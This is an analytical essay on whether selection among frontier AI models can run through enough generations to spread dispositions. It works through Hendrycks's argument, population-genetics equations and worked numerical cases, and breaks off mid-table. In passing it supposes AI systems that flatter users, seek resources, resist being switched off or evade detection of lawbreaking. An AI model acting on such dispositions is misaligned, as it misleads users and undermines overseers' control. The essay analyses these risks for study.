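# Generation counts and timescales for selection among frontier AI models

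## The claim about selection among AI systems, and what counts as a generation

Natural selection changes a population when some members leave more copies or offspring than others because of their traits. Biologists developed the idea for organisms, but it does not depend on genes, and scholars have applied it to ideas, languages, firms and computer programs. Some AI researchers now apply it to AI systems. They worry that companies and governments will keep and copy the systems that compete best, and that the dispositions that help a system spread may harm people. A disposition here means a stable tendency in how a system acts, such as flattering users or seeking resources.

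A generation is one round of copying in which the versions that did better supply more of the next round. A rare trait usually needs many generations to become common, so the worry about selection among AI systems is realistic only if they go through enough generations before developers or governments deliberately change the outcome. Generations are hard to count because "an AI system" can mean a company's whole product line, one model, a customer's edition of that model, or a single running copy, and a generation may last years or seconds depending on which is meant.

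### The argument

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, set out the worry at length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He wrote the paper for a wide audience.

He begins with the expectation that there will be many different AI systems, because armies, companies and private users want different things, several systems can work in parallel, and a varied group often decides better than any one member. He thinks it highly improbable that a single well-meaning laboratory will discover how to build human-level AI, sell it cheaply and so shape nearly every system in use.

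Next, later AIs resemble earlier ones. Developers copy or modify existing models, and even when they start from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. AIs may also imitate one another. Finally, some AIs spread more than others because more buyers adopt them and more rivals imitate them, much as other platforms imitated TikTok's short clips. Traits that help an AI get copied therefore become more common, whether or not anyone wanted them.

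Many of those traits are harmless, such as being useful, which helps a product to spread. But merely seeming useful and being hard to switch off also help it spread. Hendrycks compares two instructions, "don't break the law" and "don't get caught breaking the law". An AI under the looser instruction has more options, so on average it will do better for its owner. He calls the resulting behaviour selfish, meaning only that it spreads the system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. In his magazine essay *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks (2023) gives an example from existing technology: social media companies keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hold attention and discontinue the ones that do not, so the most addictive designs survive.

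He accepts that very strong coordination between companies and countries could stop the process, but he does not expect it by default. Whether people could instead domesticate AI, as they did dogs, depends largely on how quickly they act.

Hendrycks uses the term "natural selection" too broadly for counting generations. He declines to separate natural from artificial selection, arguing that developers mostly choose what keeps them competitive, and concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Counting generations requires distinguishing selection, which changes a population through unequal copying, from directed change, in which a developer, or an AI that designs other AIs, alters a system on purpose. For example, a company that notices its model flattering people and retrains it has changed the model in one step, with no competition between versions.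 If both processes are called selection, selection looks more powerful than unequal copying alone would make it.

### The Lewontin conditions

The argument rests on three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, stated them roughly as follows:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
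3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention).

Fitness is the number of copies or successors a version is expected to leave, relative to other versions. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission qualifies as well as genetic. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. By the same reasoning, selection among AI products could occur in a growing market where every product gains users, as long as some gain them faster than others.

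Hendrycks concludes that AI systems will meet all three conditions, which leaves only a question of degree. That seems right, but most of the uncertainty is about the degree. Very small differences in fitness and a very weak resemblance between versions are enough to meet the conditions, so a population that meets all three could take a week to change or a million years.

Lewontin treated the speed of evolution separately, starting from a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. The theorem equates the rate at which a population's average fitness rises with the heritable variance in fitness among its members. Lewontin pointed out that the theorem fails in several common situations, but he kept its qualitative lesson that variation in fitness limits the rate of evolution. He also concluded that change is faster where heritability is high, and that change per year depends on how many cycles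 of birth and death fit into a year. Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait that passes to copies or successors, from 0 to 1.

In one of his examples, evening primrose pollen carrying one version of a gene fertilises 2.7 times as many ovules as pollen carrying the other. If nothing opposes that advantage, the inferior version becomes ten times rarer in about 2.3 generations. A population in which the advantage is only 1 per cent meets the Lewontin conditions equally well, but the same formula gives about 231 generations for the same change.

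A population can meet these conditions and still not change. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) describes an invented population in which wealth varies, the rich have more children, and wealth has a heritability of 0.74. But children tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents, which exactly cancels the effect of selection. (The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, has a separate term for each effect.) The same could happen with AI models if customers favoured the more flattering ones but each round of retraining made them slightly less flattering.

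Godfrey-Smith also shows that "generation" is a simplification. Annual plants have strict generations because the whole population reproduces and dies in step, but human births are continuous, so no date separates one generation from the next. He imagines two types of organism that each split into two offspring, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual leaves the same number of offspring, so counting offspring per parent shows no difference in fitness. But A multiplies by 2 each day and B by about 1.41, so after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. AI systems are closer to this case than to annual plants, because developers release new versions at different times and old ones stay in use. Generation time, the average calendar time per round, therefore has to be calculated over overlapping rounds, and a version that developers can copy and improve sooner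 may spread for that reason alone.

### What Hendrycks says about speed

Hendrycks recognises that the number of generations matters more than the number of years. His most striking figures come from a story he labels fictional and speculative. In it, AIs build their successors and modify them hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that several generations pass in a few minutes and "millions or billions of AI generations" in a human lifetime. Over an eighty-year lifetime, a million generations would mean one every 42 minutes, and a billion would mean one every two and a half seconds.

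Hendrycks also makes claims about the speed of AI evolution outside the story, and the rates differ. In his discussion of retention, he says that change that takes evolution thousands of years could take a year among AIs. Elsewhere he says that an AI might adapt as much in hours as biology does in hundreds of thousands of years, and that adaptive systems might go through thousands of changes an hour after release. In the magazine essay, he compares AIs with fruit flies, in which scientists have seen meaningful evolution in fewer than ten generations, and suggests that AIs could evolve faster still. The boldest version is in lecture slides for a course on machine-learning safety, where Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicts a high rate of adaptation as new versions appear "on a second-by-second basis".

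These are all projections about future systems, not measurements, and most of them depend on AIs that can rewrite themselves or design other AIs. They also count different things. One program might be edited a thousand times an hour, but a generation passes only when versions with different edits compete and the better ones supply more of the next round. If new versions appear every second but the comparison that decides which to keep takes a month, the generation time is a month.

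The passages on intensity have a related problem, which is that they conflate the strength of selection with its speed. Hendrycks writes that evolutionary pressure will be high if AIs adapt rapidly, if many varied AIs exist, or if economic or international competition is intense. In the slides, he judges competition and variation both likely to be high, without putting a figure on either. But the strength of selection is the advantage a trait brings per round, which does not depend on how long a round lasts. Conflating the two hides the possibility of strong selection on a slow cycle, which is roughly what Hendrycks's own history of the field looks like. In that history, developers go through four stages over several decades, moving from hand-written rules to hand-crafted features, then to features the machine learned under human supervision, and most recently to learning without supervision,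 giving up some transparency at each step.

He says in the appendix that a sceptic who expects only weak selection would have to show that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few different agents, and that there will be little competition. One can try to measure all three.

### Terms for AI systems

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights, first using enormous amounts of text and other data, and then by rewarding good answers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available when it is released. Fine-tuning is further, shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task or a manner of speaking. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that a business places before every conversation to alter how the model acts without changing the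 weights.

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a company may run huge numbers of them at once from the same weights. A variant is a version that differs from its competitors in a trait its copies or successors inherit. A lineage is a chain of versions, each derived from the one before.

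Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators, which produce copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact as wholes with their environment and so cause some replicators to leave more copies than others (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Units and Levels of Selection*). In AI, the replicator and the interactor are often different things. A user deals with an instance, but a developer usually carries forward a set of weights or a page of instructions.

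### Four levels at which to count

One can count generations among developers, model versions, customised versions or running instances. The generation lengths below are rough orders of magnitude, judged from how long the work at each level takes.

| Level | What passes on | What can differ | Rough length of a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training methods, data, ways of grading answers, business strategy | Priorities, safety rules, grading practices | One to several years |
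| Model version | Weights, design, training data, sometimes a model's own outputs as lessons for its successor | Abilities and dispositions that training produced | Months to a year or so |
| Customised version | System prompts, fine-tuning data, tool settings | Tone, instructions, permissions | Days to months |
| Running instance | Normally nothing new; sometimes saved notes or memories | The conversation so far, chance variation in output | Seconds to hours, longer for long tasks |

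To see how much the choice of level matters, suppose that AI tutors differ in how much they flatter their users, and that people tend to stay with the ones that flatter them more. Hendrycks describes this mechanism, in which training can produce a "yes man" if people reward a model for what they believe to be right.

Suppose the population is five AI developers. Two grade their models' answers by asking users which they liked, and three pay specialists to check them. The two that rely on users grow faster. After a couple of years, one of the other three has switched to user ratings and another has closed, so the practice that leads to flattery has gone from two companies in five to three in four. That is one generation. With only five companies, a lawsuit or a lucky funding round could easily have produced the same result. Biologists use the term "drift" for change that results from chance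 in which versions leave copies.

Suppose one of these companies trains three candidates for its next model, which differ slightly in how much they flatter users. Trial users prefer the most flattering one, so the company releases it and starts work on a successor. This round of selection among three variants takes perhaps six months. How much flattery the successor inherits depends on how the engineers build it. If they start from the released model's weights, much of it may carry over. If they train from scratch, only the tendencies that come from the data and the grading will return. The engineers may also notice the flattery and train it out, which would be directed change.

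Customisation is quicker and involves far more variants. A thousand tutoring businesses license the released model, and some instruct the tutor in their system prompts to praise every attempt. Those businesses keep more subscribers, and competitors copy the wording within weeks. Text can be copied almost perfectly, so heritability is high. But only the instructions have spread. The underlying model hasn't changed, and when the company replaces it, the same instructions may produce more or less flattery.

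A single session does not normally count as a generation, because its variations are not passed on. Suppose one instance of an AI tutor happens to praise a student a little more than another would have, so she stays an extra hour. The instance ends when she closes the window, and her next session starts from the same weights and prompt, without the extra praise having changed either. A million such sessions in a day are a million trials of one version and no generations. There are important exceptions. An agent may save notes that other instances later read, or the company may use the conversations to train the next model. In the second case, the round of selection ends only when the next model comes out, months later.

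The short rounds are at one end of the table and lasting inheritance is mostly at the other. An estimate that combines the seconds-long rounds of running instances with the inherited weights of model versions counts generations that never took place. For evolution to happen second by second, instances would have to pass lasting differences to their successors, and those successors would have to compete just as quickly. Hendrycks foresees such AIs, but the large generation counts hold only if they exist, and only at the level where they operate.

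Selection can also act in opposite directions at different levels. Lewontin describes a gene in house mice, called t, that is present in about 85 per cent of the effective sperm of males with one copy. Males with two copies are sterile, and a small group left with only such males dies out. The gene's frequency in the species depends on all three effects. Flattery could similarly spread among system prompts while driving away a developer's customers who want accurate answers. Lewontin expected selection among populations to be weaker than selection among individuals in nearly every case, because a population usually outlasts many individuals. For the same reason, selection among developers should be slower than selection among prompts.

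### The quantities that matter

At any one level, five quantities bear on whether selection has had enough generations:

- the number of variants in competition, since with very few of them chance can outweigh merit;
- the generation time;
- the heritability of the disposition in question;
- the strength of selection, meaning how much more often a version with the disposition leaves copies, per round;
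- the time until intervention, meaning how long the process runs before a developer or government changes the outcome on purpose.

Dividing the time until intervention by the generation time gives the number of rounds available. The number of rounds a given change needs depends on the strength of selection and the heritability. If only half of a difference passes on, each round produces roughly half as much change. With the 1 per cent advantage from earlier, perfect inheritance and a population large enough that chance has little effect, making the less flattering tutor ten times rarer takes about 231 rounds. This takes about 115 years if a round lasts six months, about four and a half years if it lasts a week, and under four minutes if it lasts a second.

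## What population genetics says about few variants and few generations

Those waiting times assume perfect inheritance and a very large population. Frontier AI models meet neither condition, because a handful of companies release a handful of models each, and a successor only partly resembles its predecessor. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how the make-up of populations changes, has equations for small populations and imperfect inheritance. These equations do not depend on DNA, so we can use them with figures for AI models.

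### The Price equation and the breeder's equation

The most general of them is the Price equation, which George Price developed around 1970. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives it in a few lines, then presents a new theorem about AIs that design their successors.

Suppose that a population consists of several variants of an AI tutor. Variant i has a share xᵢ of the population and a score zᵢ for some trait, say how much it flatters its users. Its relative fitness wᵢ is the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number. Selection multiplies each share by the relative fitness, so after one round variant i's descendants have a share of xᵢwᵢ. Those descendants may differ from the original, and zᵢ′ stands for their average score. If Z is the population's average before the round and Z′ the average after it, then

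Z′ = Σ xᵢwᵢzᵢ′

where Σ means the sum over all variants. Subtracting Z and splitting the difference into two parts gives

Z′ − Z = Σ xᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σ xᵢwᵢ(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

Because relative fitness averages 1, the first sum is the covariance of fitness and trait, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. The result is the Price equation:

change in Z = Cov(w, z) + Σ xᵢwᵢ(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The covariance is the contribution of selection, and it is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The remaining term covers changes to the trait during copying, whether accidental or intended, so it includes a developer's deliberate changes.

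Suppose three AI tutors have equal shares of the population and flattery scores of 2, 4 and 6, and they leave one, two and three copies respectively. Selection alone raises the average score from 4 to about 4.67. If retraining also lowers every successor's score by half a point, the average rises by only about 0.17. If retraining lowers every score by two-thirds of a point, the average doesn't change, as in Godfrey-Smith's population of rich and poor parents.

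When variation shrinks, covariance shrinks too, but correlation may not. Eliezer Yudkowsky emphasizes this in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He imagines a microscopic machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a mutant that does so every 999.99999 seconds. Even if the mutation were perfectly correlated with copying speed, the mutant would need more than a billion rounds of copying to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. Similarly, if companies train on similar text and grade answers in similar ways, their models may differ too little in disposition for selection to have much effect.

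Animal and plant breeders use a simpler equation. Suppose that successors keep, on average, a fixed fraction of whatever set their parents apart from the rest of the population. The Price equation then reduces to

R = h²S

- R is the response to selection, the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.
- S is the selection differential, the amount by which the average of the chosen parents exceeds the average of the whole population. It equals Cov(w, z).
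- h² is the heritability itself, not its square. The notation is a historical convention.

If the tutors that a company carries forward score one point above average on flattery, and heritability is 0.5, the next generation will average half a point above the current average. The breeder's equation, which gives this result, leaves out any change that affects all successors alike, such as retraining against flattery, so that effect has to be added separately.

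### How long a better variant takes to spread

Some traits are simply present or absent, like a particular instruction in a system prompt. Let q be the share of the population that has the trait. Let s be its advantage, so that variants with the trait leave 1 + s copies for every copy that the others leave. The odds of having the trait, q/(1 − q), then grow by a factor of 1 + s each round. After t rounds they have grown by (1 + s) multiplied by itself t times, and taking logarithms gives

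t = [change in ln(q/(1 − q))] / ln(1 + s)

When a variant grows from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, its odds rise from 1/99 to 99, and the natural logarithm of the odds rises by 9.19. Dividing 9.19 by ln(1 + s) gives the number of rounds this takes.

| Advantage per round | Rounds from 1% to 99% | With six-month rounds | With one-day rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 924 | 462 years | 2.5 years |
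| 10 per cent | 96 | 48 years | 96 days |
| Twofold | 13 | 6.6 years | 13 days |

At the pace of model releases, even a variant that leaves twice as many successors as its rivals takes more than six years to go from rare to nearly universal. Much of that time passes while the variant is either very rare or already nearly universal. Going from 20 per cent to 80 per cent takes 29 rounds at a 10 per cent advantage, but only four at a twofold advantage. A disposition that is already fairly common can therefore become dominant much sooner than one that starts in a single model.

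The formula assumes perfect copying and a constant advantage. A constant advantage is doubtful for many dispositions. For example, a flattering tutor may gain users quickly while its rivals are blunt, but gain none once they all flatter. The last part of the spread would then take longer than the table shows.

### Chance when few variants compete

The formula also assumes that the population is large enough for luck to average out, but ten variants are too few. A trait that only one of them has is already at a frequency of 10 per cent, yet one unlucky round can remove it.

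Suppose ten tutors are equally good, and each new version derives from a predecessor picked at random. Some tutors will leave no successors, and eventually every version will descend from just one of the original ten. Each tutor has a one in ten chance of being that ancestor. Population geneticists call this process drift. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) points out that in a population of N, a single copy with no advantage has a 1/N chance of taking over.

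A new variant usually disappears even if it has a real advantage. In a large population, its chance of taking over is roughly twice its advantage, or 6 per cent for an advantage of 3 per cent. With only ten variants, the standard approximation gives the same variant a 13 per cent chance, only slightly above the 10 per cent it would have with no advantage. A 10 per cent advantage raises the chance to 21 per cent.

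The usual rule of thumb is to multiply the population size by a variant's advantage. If the product is well below 1, chance largely decides the outcome, and if it is well above 1, selection does. Hledík and colleagues calculated how strongly selection controls which of two versions of a gene a population ends up with, and found that this control rises most steeply where the product is about 1. In another of their examples, the population was 40 and the advantage 5 per cent (a product of 2). After 500 generations the better version was more likely to prevail but far from certain to do so, partly because mutation kept bringing back the worse one.

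By this rule, an advantage has to exceed roughly 10 per cent to have much effect among ten variants, but only 0.1 per cent among 1,000. Running more instances of the same ten models does not lower this threshold, because there are still only ten variants.

### Two worked cases

The following figures use invented inputs to show how the number of variants and the number of generations affect the result. They are not estimates for any real models.

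Suppose that ten variants compete in each round and the developer copies only the most successful. Disposition and success both follow bell curves and are measured in standard deviations (about two-thirds of a bell-shaped population lies within one standard deviation of its average). Heritability is 0.5, which here means that half the variance in the disposition passes intact to successors and the other half is lost. The correlation between disposition and success is 0.2, so the disposition explains only 4 per cent of the variance in success, and price, speed, accuracy and everything else explain the rest. Each round of development produces as much new variation as the last round of selection removed.

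If success follows a bell curve, the most successful of ten variants is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Its lead in the disposition is a fifth as large, 0.31 standard deviations, which is the selection differential S. With half of that lead heritable, the response R is about 0.15 standard deviations per generation, or 1.2 over eight generations.

But choosing a single winner each round also adds a lot of chance variation. The heritable part of the disposition varies among the ten with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the winner passes on whatever value it has. These random steps partly cancel out, so their spread grows with the square root of the number of rounds, reaching 0.7 × √8, or about 2, after eight rounds. If many separate industries went through this process, their average shift would be 1.2, but a typical industry would land about 2 away from that average.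 Roughly 27 per cent would end up with less of the disposition than they started with, even though selection favoured it throughout.

Better measurement would not help, because even if a billion users identified the best tutor without error, they would choose it mainly for its other qualities and get whatever tendency to flatter it had. Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it sits near a useful one.

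Now suppose that 1,000 variants compete, the best 100 supply the next round, and this repeats for 100 generations. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so S is 0.35 and R is about 0.175, only slightly more than before. Over 100 generations the shift is about 17.5. Averaging over 100 winners cuts the scatter per round to a tenth, about 0.07, and the accumulated scatter over 100 rounds is only 0.7.

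The two cases differ both in population size and in the number of rounds. The table separates the two effects.

| Variants competing | Variants copied | Generations | Expected shift | Chance scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 15.4 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 17.5 | 0.7 |

More generations mainly increase the shift, while more variants mainly reduce the scatter. With ten variants and one winner, the expected shift exceeds the scatter after about 21 rounds, or a little over ten years at six months per round. With 1,000 variants, it does so in the first round.

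The shift of 17.5 should not be taken literally, because it depends on fresh variation in every generation and any real disposition would probably reach some limit long before that. Without fresh variation, copying can't take a population beyond its most extreme original member, which among 1,000 variants would have a heritable lead of about 2.3 standard deviations. If only one variant were copied, no variation would then remain after a single round.

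Stricter selection would increase the scatter along with the expected shift. Copying only the best of 1,000 would nearly double the expected shift per round, to 0.32, but would bring the scatter per round back to 0.7. Plant and animal breeders face a related trade-off. Hledík and colleagues note that, beyond a certain point, stronger selection increases the immediate response but reduces the long-term one, because it uses up diversity.

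The ten-variant case would be much less random if disposition and success were more strongly correlated or if there were more developers. With a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.2, eight rounds would produce a shift of 4.9 with a scatter of 1.8, and nearly every industry would move in the favoured direction. If the correlation stayed at 0.2 but five companies each ran the eight rounds independently, their average would still shift by 1.2, but its scatter would fall to 0.9. Having few variants therefore gives little protection against a disposition that largely decides which model wins, though it does protect against one that helps only a little.

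### How much information selection supplies

Selection can also be measured by the information it adds. A bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities, and choosing one of n variants adds at most log₂(n) bits. Choosing one of ten therefore adds at most 3.3 bits, and eight such rounds add at most about 27. That is enough to pick out one item in 100 million, or to store a little over three typed characters.

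Most of that information will be unrelated to any one disposition, because buyers and developers choose models for many reasons. Hledík and colleagues measure information by how much selection changes the probabilities of different outcomes compared with chance alone. By that measure, eight rounds in the ten-variant case provide only about a quarter of a bit about the disposition.

Biologists disagree about the equivalent limit for organisms. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends his 1995 result that a species averaging N offspring per pair can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. If a pair has 16 offspring and two survive to breed, the limit is three bits. Worden counts information in observable traits, so a species that goes from an even mixture of blue and brown eyes to all blue gains one bit. Selection may add information much more slowly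 than Worden's limit allows. If blue-eyed individuals leave 20 per cent more offspring, the spread formula gives about 25 generations for them to go from half the population to 99 per cent, a gain of slightly less than one bit.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a population that varies only by mutation gains up to about one bit per generation. If parents also mix their genes, the gain per generation can be roughly the square root of the number of bits in the genome, perhaps 10,000 bits for humans. Worden objects that MacKay adds up the contributions of separate genes. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme fails, however well the others work, and complex organs tolerate faulty parts even less.

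In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that the meaningful part of the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes. He based this on a limit of about one bit per generation and on the rate of copying errors. His simulation failed to reproduce the result, and he added a warning to the post. A later summary on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, traced the error to the assumption that each death removes only one harmful mutation. Individuals with many harmful mutations are more likely to die, so one death can remove several.

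Hledík and colleagues largely explain why the answers differ. They prove a general limit that can exceed the early limits by a factor of the population size, but only when selection on each gene is weak. In a population of 10,000, modest differences in fitness could in theory add about 600 bits per generation, though they doubt that human evolution ever went so fast. When selection is so strong that only carriers of one variant reproduce and it takes over in a single generation, the early limit is correct.

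Copying one winner out of ten is that extreme case, so the figure of 27 bits holds. The same strict limit does not apply to thousands of system prompts whose writers borrow good phrases from one another, because such borrowing resembles the mixing of genes, and many small advantages could spread at once.

It is also not always clear how many bits a trait requires. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows that counting the parts of a genome in which any change does harm can give a badly wrong answer. It uses a standard model in which every site in a genome affects the value of every other. A population that starts with a random genome of five million sites should stop improving after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single mutation would be harmful. Selection has then altered about one site in 300,000, and the rest of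 the sequence is as random as it was at the start, but a simple count would attribute ten million bits to selection.

More generations don't always bring more adaptation. When the parts of a system depend heavily on one another, selection can reach a point within a few generations where no further small change improves the system.

### Yudkowsky's argument about firms

Yudkowsky wrote his essay on corporations in reply to Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would go on indefinitely wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that this says nothing about how much selection there will be. In his view, complex adaptations need all of the following, over many rounds:

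- entities that replicate;
- substantial variation in their characteristics;
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce;
- a lasting correlation between the two;
- accurate inheritance over many generations;
- frequent births, so that new members regularly make up a significant part of the breeding population.

Firms vary, compete and go bankrupt, but he thought they fell far short of the other requirements. A firm occasionally spins off another, but much of its character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied. If great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, selection can accumulate changes over no more than about four generations. DNA copying introduces about one error per hundred million bases per generation. That is accurate enough to preserve a gene with a 3 per cent advantage for the 768 generations he allows for it to spread, after which a second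 gene that depends on it can spread too. (The spread formula gives a similar figure, about 780, for a gene to go from one copy in a population of 100,000 to all but one.) He reckoned that even if corporations copied themselves as accurately as DNA does, they would be "at most ten generations" into the earliest stage of life.

He accepts that bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, so the survivors are better than average. Stars that burn out early are also missing from the night sky, but nobody expects later stars to inherit the traits that made others burn longer. When a firm has an elaborate structure that works, human intelligence designed most of it, and selection by bankruptcy added a few bits of information at most.

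The essayist Gwern reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. He writes that firms have variation and selection but don't replicate. If they did, we would expect copies of the best-run company to have taken over industry after industry, but large differences in efficiency persist for years. Bankruptcy also provides very little information, because a firm makes millions or billions of decisions and whether it goes bankrupt is a single bit that nobody can trace to the decisions that mattered.

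Readers of Yudkowsky's essay fairly objected to its emphasis on corporate parents and children, since companies can copy a rival's successful idea without reproducing. One reader cited the economist Eric Beinhocker's view that selection acts on business plans rather than on companies. Another doubted that people copy plans accurately enough for that. The objection also applies to AI developers, who can adopt a competitor's training method without descending from that competitor.

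How much of Yudkowsky's case carries over to AI models depends on which of his conditions one considers.

Over ten generations, a trait with a 3 per cent advantage per generation spreads from 1 per cent of the population to only 1.3 per cent, while one with a twofold advantage reaches 91 per cent. Ten generations are therefore too few for selection to spread a trait with a slight advantage, but they can be enough for a trait that makes a large difference to whether people keep a model. Such traits need not be rare, since a company may cancel a model that users dislike and build on the one they prefer.

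**Copying fidelity.** AI models can be copied much more faithfully than firms. A developer can copy weights perfectly, and Gwern contrasts corporations with software such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose copies play as well as the original. But a successor trained from scratch may be more like a corporate spin-off. Suppose that each new model keeps half of its predecessor's departure from a fixed baseline set by the training data. In the ten-variant case, the expected shift would then level off at 0.31 standard deviations, however many rounds followed, instead of reaching 1.2 after eight rounds and 15.4 after 100. The larger figures also use a factor of 0.5, but they assume that the heritable half of each gain is permanent, whereas here every gain keeps fading.

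Poor copying can change which variant does best. In a biological model that Harris describes, fitness peaks at certain trait values, and offspring's traits scatter around their parents'. A population on a lower but broader peak can outgrow one on a higher, narrower peak because most of its offspring stay on the peak. If the scatter is as wide as the peak, the population's long-run growth falls to 62 per cent of the maximum when fitness depends on one trait, and to 9 per cent when it depends on five. A finely tuned disposition that raises a model's success but rarely survives retraining would be at a similar disadvantage.

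Yudkowsky observes that generations are better measured by the share of the population that is newly created than by a simple count. If each release replaces a quarter of the models in use, one full generation takes about four releases. The self-copying machines he describes would stop evolving once they had used up the available matter, unless old ones regularly broke down and made room. AI companies retire models, so new models can keep replacing old ones, but a release that few people adopt adds little to the generation count.

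The strength of his conclusion also depends on what selection has to produce. He was writing about complex adaptations, which he estimated take hundreds of bits to specify. Worden uses a smaller example, a new sense organ or a way of evading predators that needs 40 bits. Choosing one of ten variants supplies 3.3 bits per round, so 40 bits would take at least 12 rounds and 300 bits about 90, even if every choice served only that purpose. On these figures, selection alone could not have built an elaborate scheme for deceiving users in eight rounds.

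Making models more inclined to do something they already do takes far less selection. Selecting the most flattering 1 per cent of a population requires 6.6 bits, which is the most that two rounds of choosing one model in ten can supply. If users chose tutors purely for flattery, and half of each difference in flattery were heritable, the average model would be as flattering as the original top 1 per cent after about three rounds. If the correlation between users' choices and flattery were only 0.2, this would take about 15 rounds on average, and results would vary enough to make the outcome uncertain.

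One reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave an example that doesn't require mutations to accumulate. In it, self-copying machines have a circuit that controls when they stop. A single mutation disables the circuit in one machine, and its descendants copy without limit. One step of selection is enough to make the fault dangerous because all the complicated machinery already existed.

Worden allows for something similar, because his speed limit applies only to the long-run average. If a mole's genes still held the instructions for an eye but the eye's development was switched off, the mole's descendants could regain sight within a few generations. A model might likewise learn a harmful disposition from its training text, and fine-tuning might suppress it without removing it. If the suppression failed in one variant and that variant sold better, selection would only have to spread the disposition,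 which takes far fewer rounds than building one.

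## Mathematical models built for AI populations

Hendrycks made his case without equations. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in April 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and asked why Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion (a probability of doom above 80 per cent, by Cowen's account) without building one.

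Cowen wanted a model with two features. First, in the early days of AI, people will copy and recommend the systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and he doubted that most people want a ruthless assistant. Second, people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie a worker's reward to results that the employer can observe. If AIs did no useful work even under such contracts, people might stop investing in them, which would also be a form of selection. The flattering tutor also pleases its users, and Cowen admitted that it was unclear where selection for pleasing people would lead over time.

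Three theoretical papers from 2026 include human choices in their equations, representing people as evaluators who pick among variants, users who restart or penalise AI systems, or owners who allocate computing power.

### Selection, inherited learning and search

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026), both at MIT, ask how many generations a population needs to catch up after its environment changes. They adapt a model that Lo used earlier to study how selection shapes human behaviour.

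Each individual takes one of two actions, a or b, and only one action succeeds in each generation. Action a succeeds with probability p, and b succeeds otherwise. Individuals that chose the failed action leave no offspring. A lineage inherits a probability f of taking action a. If all its members always took the likelier action, the lineage would die out the first time that action failed. It grows fastest in the long run when f equals p, so that its members are divided between the actions in proportion to each action's chance of success.

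Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong f its growth regret:

regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when f equals p. Near that point, halving the gap between f and p removes about three-quarters of the regret.

In the main example, p jumps permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. A lineage stuck at 0.4 then has a regret of 0.081, which means that it typically grows about 8 per cent less per generation than a lineage at 0.6. At the start, only one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt:

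- With selection alone, which they call Darwinian evolution, no lineage changes its behaviour. The adapted lineage simply outgrows the other.
- With inherited learning, or Lamarckian evolution, the maladapted lineage also closes a fixed fraction λ of its remaining gap each generation, and its descendants keep the improvement.
- With agent-directed evolution, the maladapted lineage first creates n variants of itself. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum ρ. An outside evaluator picks the best one, and learning continues from there.

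Selection operates in all three cases, but when it acts alone, the adapted lineage has to grow from rare to common. The time this takes grows roughly as ln(1/q₀)/Δ, where q₀ is the lineage's starting share and Δ is its growth advantage. Here q₀ is 1/10,000 and Δ is 0.081, so the lineage needs about 9.21/0.081 ≈ 114 generations to draw level. Making it ten times rarer adds another 28. The model leaves out mutation, so selection never produces the right behaviour if it is absent at the start. These results agree with the earlier formula for the spread of a better variant, with an advantage of about 8.4 per cent per round.

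When learning is inherited, the common lineage can improve, so the population does not have to wait for another lineage to replace it. Lo and Zhao simulated 200,000 histories to find how many generations the population takes to cut its regret to 1 per cent of the starting level. They do not specify how long a generation lasts, so the last two columns convert their results to calendar time using two assumed generation lengths.

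| Mechanism | Generations | With six-month generations | With one-day generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 | 73 years | 5 months |
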